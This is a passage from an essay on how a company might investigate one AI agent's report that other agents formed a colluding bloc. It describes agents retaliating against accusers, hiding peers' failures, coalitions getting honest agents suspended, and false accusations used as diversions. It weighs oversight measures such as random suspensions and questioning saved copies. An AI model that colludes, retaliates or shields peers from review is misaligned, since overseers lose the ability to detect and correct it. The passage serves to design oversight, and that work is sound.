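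They could also retaliate. The review agent could reject the bug-fixer's work, the test agent could report faults that aren't there, and any of them could write in a shared file that the bug-fixer is unreliable. Nobody knows whether such a threat would keep an AI agent quiet, but it might if training had rewarded the agent for completing tasks.

An AI agent may lose very little by retaliating, and the less it loses, the more often the principal has to intervene. If the agent in the example above lost a tenth as much, the principal would have to intervene in about 22% of the cases where the monitor reported nothing, instead of 5%. It would be cheaper for the payments company to make retaliation difficult. A person or an unrelated model could review the bug-fixer's work for a few months, and the company could stop the other agents from writing to any file that affects how others treat the bug-fixer.

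The engineer can also investigate without the accused noticing, an option the model leaves out. If she reads backups and questions saved copies on an isolated machine, the accused have nothing from which to infer that someone reported them. Random interventions are important only when she takes a measure the accused can see.

For those cases, the company could routinely suspend each team of agents for a day at random, about once every 20 days, and inspect its files. A suspension after a real report would then reveal much less, as long as it looked like the others, and someone would already be prepared to take over the work. The inspections might also find a bloc that no agent had reported.

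Models may keep quiet even when nobody threatens them, and better protection for accusers would not prevent that. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that protected their peers without being threatened. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers warned that agents might be reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures in other systems.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal channel for reports by AI agents. The channel replaces the reporting agent's name with a pseudonym and keeps the real name in a protected store. Only designated investigators can look up the name, and the system logs every access. A report qualifies for protection only if the agent had legitimate access to the information and the report alleges real wrongdoing and does not contradict itself or reliable evidence. The report must normally go first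 to the organisation's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator.

Slavkovik and colleagues designed the channel for agents to report on the organisations that make or deploy them. They consider reports about other agents the hardest to argue for, because it is unclear how much one agent can know about another. The consistency test is also easy to pass, and Curveball's story would have passed it for a long time. The test can help decide whether to open an investigation, but not whom to believe.

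### A ladder of responses

The table shows how far the engineer could go at each stage. She should judge each of the three accused agents separately, because the evidence may be much stronger against one than against the others.

| Response | What it requires | What would reverse it | What the accused may answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer observation, with tests on saved copies | A specific report from an agent that could have known | No finding by a date set in advance | Nothing yet, though the engineer can question the copies |
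| A person's approval for risky changes | One confirmed detail, even if the accuser could have planted it | An innocent explanation, or proof that the accuser planted it | It can justify each change, without learning of the report |
| Suspension | A match with a record the accuser could not alter, or harm that could come before the checks are finished | A fixed end date, unless a person renews it for stated reasons | It sees the evidence but not the source, and can name records that would clear it |
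| Removal, with a copy saved | Independent evidence that connects this agent with a harmful act or plan | New evidence, or proof that the accuser forged or hid something important | Its saved copy answers the whole case before someone who did not order the suspension |
| Deletion | The same evidence, and a decision that nobody will need the copy again | Nothing | The same as for removal, before the deletion |

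The ladder sets a higher bar for suspension than the 0.5% threshold does. A visible suspension may expose the source and warn the accused, and an accuser can exploit it, so the harm it does is often well above 1. Waiting can also be harmless. If the only danger is next month's changeover, a suspension that starts the day before prevents as much harm as one that starts today, and the engineer can use the weeks in between to gather evidence. She should suspend the agents immediately if they could do serious damage tonight.

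Deleting an accused agent is almost never worthwhile, because taking it out of service and saving a copy protects the company just as well, and the copy may later clear the agent or incriminate the accuser. Pei and Strulovici found that very harsh penalties can also make witnesses' reports less informative. The company rents its models, so it would have to ask the supplier to preserve the exact model version.

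Giving the accused a chance to answer makes the decision more accurate as well as fairer. An innocent agent may know why a file looks odd, or which record would show who wrote the notes. With human witnesses, this conflicts with protecting the source, because the details of a charge often reveal who made it. With AI agents, the engineer can put the full accusation to a saved copy of the accused agent on an isolated machine, where the copy cannot retaliate or warn anyone.

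A saved copy may argue badly or simply deny everything, so the company should also assign a person or an unrelated model to look for the best innocent explanation of the evidence. That reviewer should have the same access to the logs as the engineer and should not depend on her for approval.

### What happens to the accuser

If the investigation confirms the report, the company should give the bug-fixer what it promised, but hold part of it back in case the engineer later finds a member that the bug-fixer concealed. The bug-fixer should not get its rivals' work. By its own account, it took part in a bloc for most of six weeks, and one true report does not make it trustworthy. The company could keep it at work with fewer permissions. Resetting it would break any promise of amnesty and show other agents that confessing is dangerous.

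The report will most likely remain unresolved, and an organisation can easily treat this as a finding of innocence. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe a Vermont police officer who was acquitted of harassing a colleague. The jury heard from only one complainant because the court barred four other witnesses from testifying about similar behaviour. His department, which had suspended him, reinstated him immediately after the verdict. The jury had decided only that the state had not proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt, which did not settle whether the department should employ him.

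If the report is unresolved, the accused agents should return to work when their suspension ends, perhaps with a person still approving their riskiest changes. The accuser should get its deposit back but no reward, and should work apart from the agents it named. If the engineer punished it for failing to prove its case, the company itself would be retaliating against a witness. She should save the evidence and set a date to look at it again.

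If the report is **refuted**, the engineer should determine whether the accuser lied or made an honest mistake. If it was a mistake, she should find out what misled the agent, perhaps an odd file or a false entry in its memory, and correct it before another agent draws the same conclusion. If the accuser lied, it should lose its deposit and its position. The engineer should then save a copy of the accuser, reopen its earlier reports and check whether it was protecting another agent.

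In either case, she has to restore the accused agents' permissions and correct the records. If the accusation stays in a shared memory file, other agents may keep repeating it, as analysts kept using a known fabricator's report about Iraq.

### Whether to act on an AI's word at all

Some companies may prefer to ignore accusations from AI agents altogether. If agents can get one another suspended, they gain some control over the systems that are supposed to check them, and a coalition could get the honest agents most likely to expose it suspended. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract confidential information. They also warn against "random snitching", in which agents send allegations to whomever they choose.

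A company could avoid these dangers by acting only on what its own inspections find, but ignoring the bug-fixer is also risky. At 17%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.17 × 200 = 34, while suspending the agents has an expected loss of about 0.8 from wrongful suspension. Doing nothing has the lower expected loss only if the accuser has picked a week when a wrongful suspension would mean a loss of 60, which raises the expected loss from suspending the agents to about 50. By ignoring reports, the company would also lose its best guide to which of thousands of possible groups of agents to inspect. And once agents learned that nobody acts on reports, a bloc would no longer need to threaten anyone.

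When the only evidence is an agent's word, a reasonable compromise is for the company to take only those steps it would be willing to take with agents chosen at random. This permits inspections, tests on copies, extra approvals, and short suspensions with cover arranged for the agent's work. It rules out removing an agent, and it leaves a dishonest accuser with little to gain.

The company can protect the changeover without deciding whom to believe. For that day, it could have people or an unrelated model do the work of the three accused agents, and also withdraw access from the bug-fixer and the agent that manages passwords. These steps would keep the three from carrying out their plan if the accusation is true, or the agents behind the accusation from carrying out theirs if it is a diversion.
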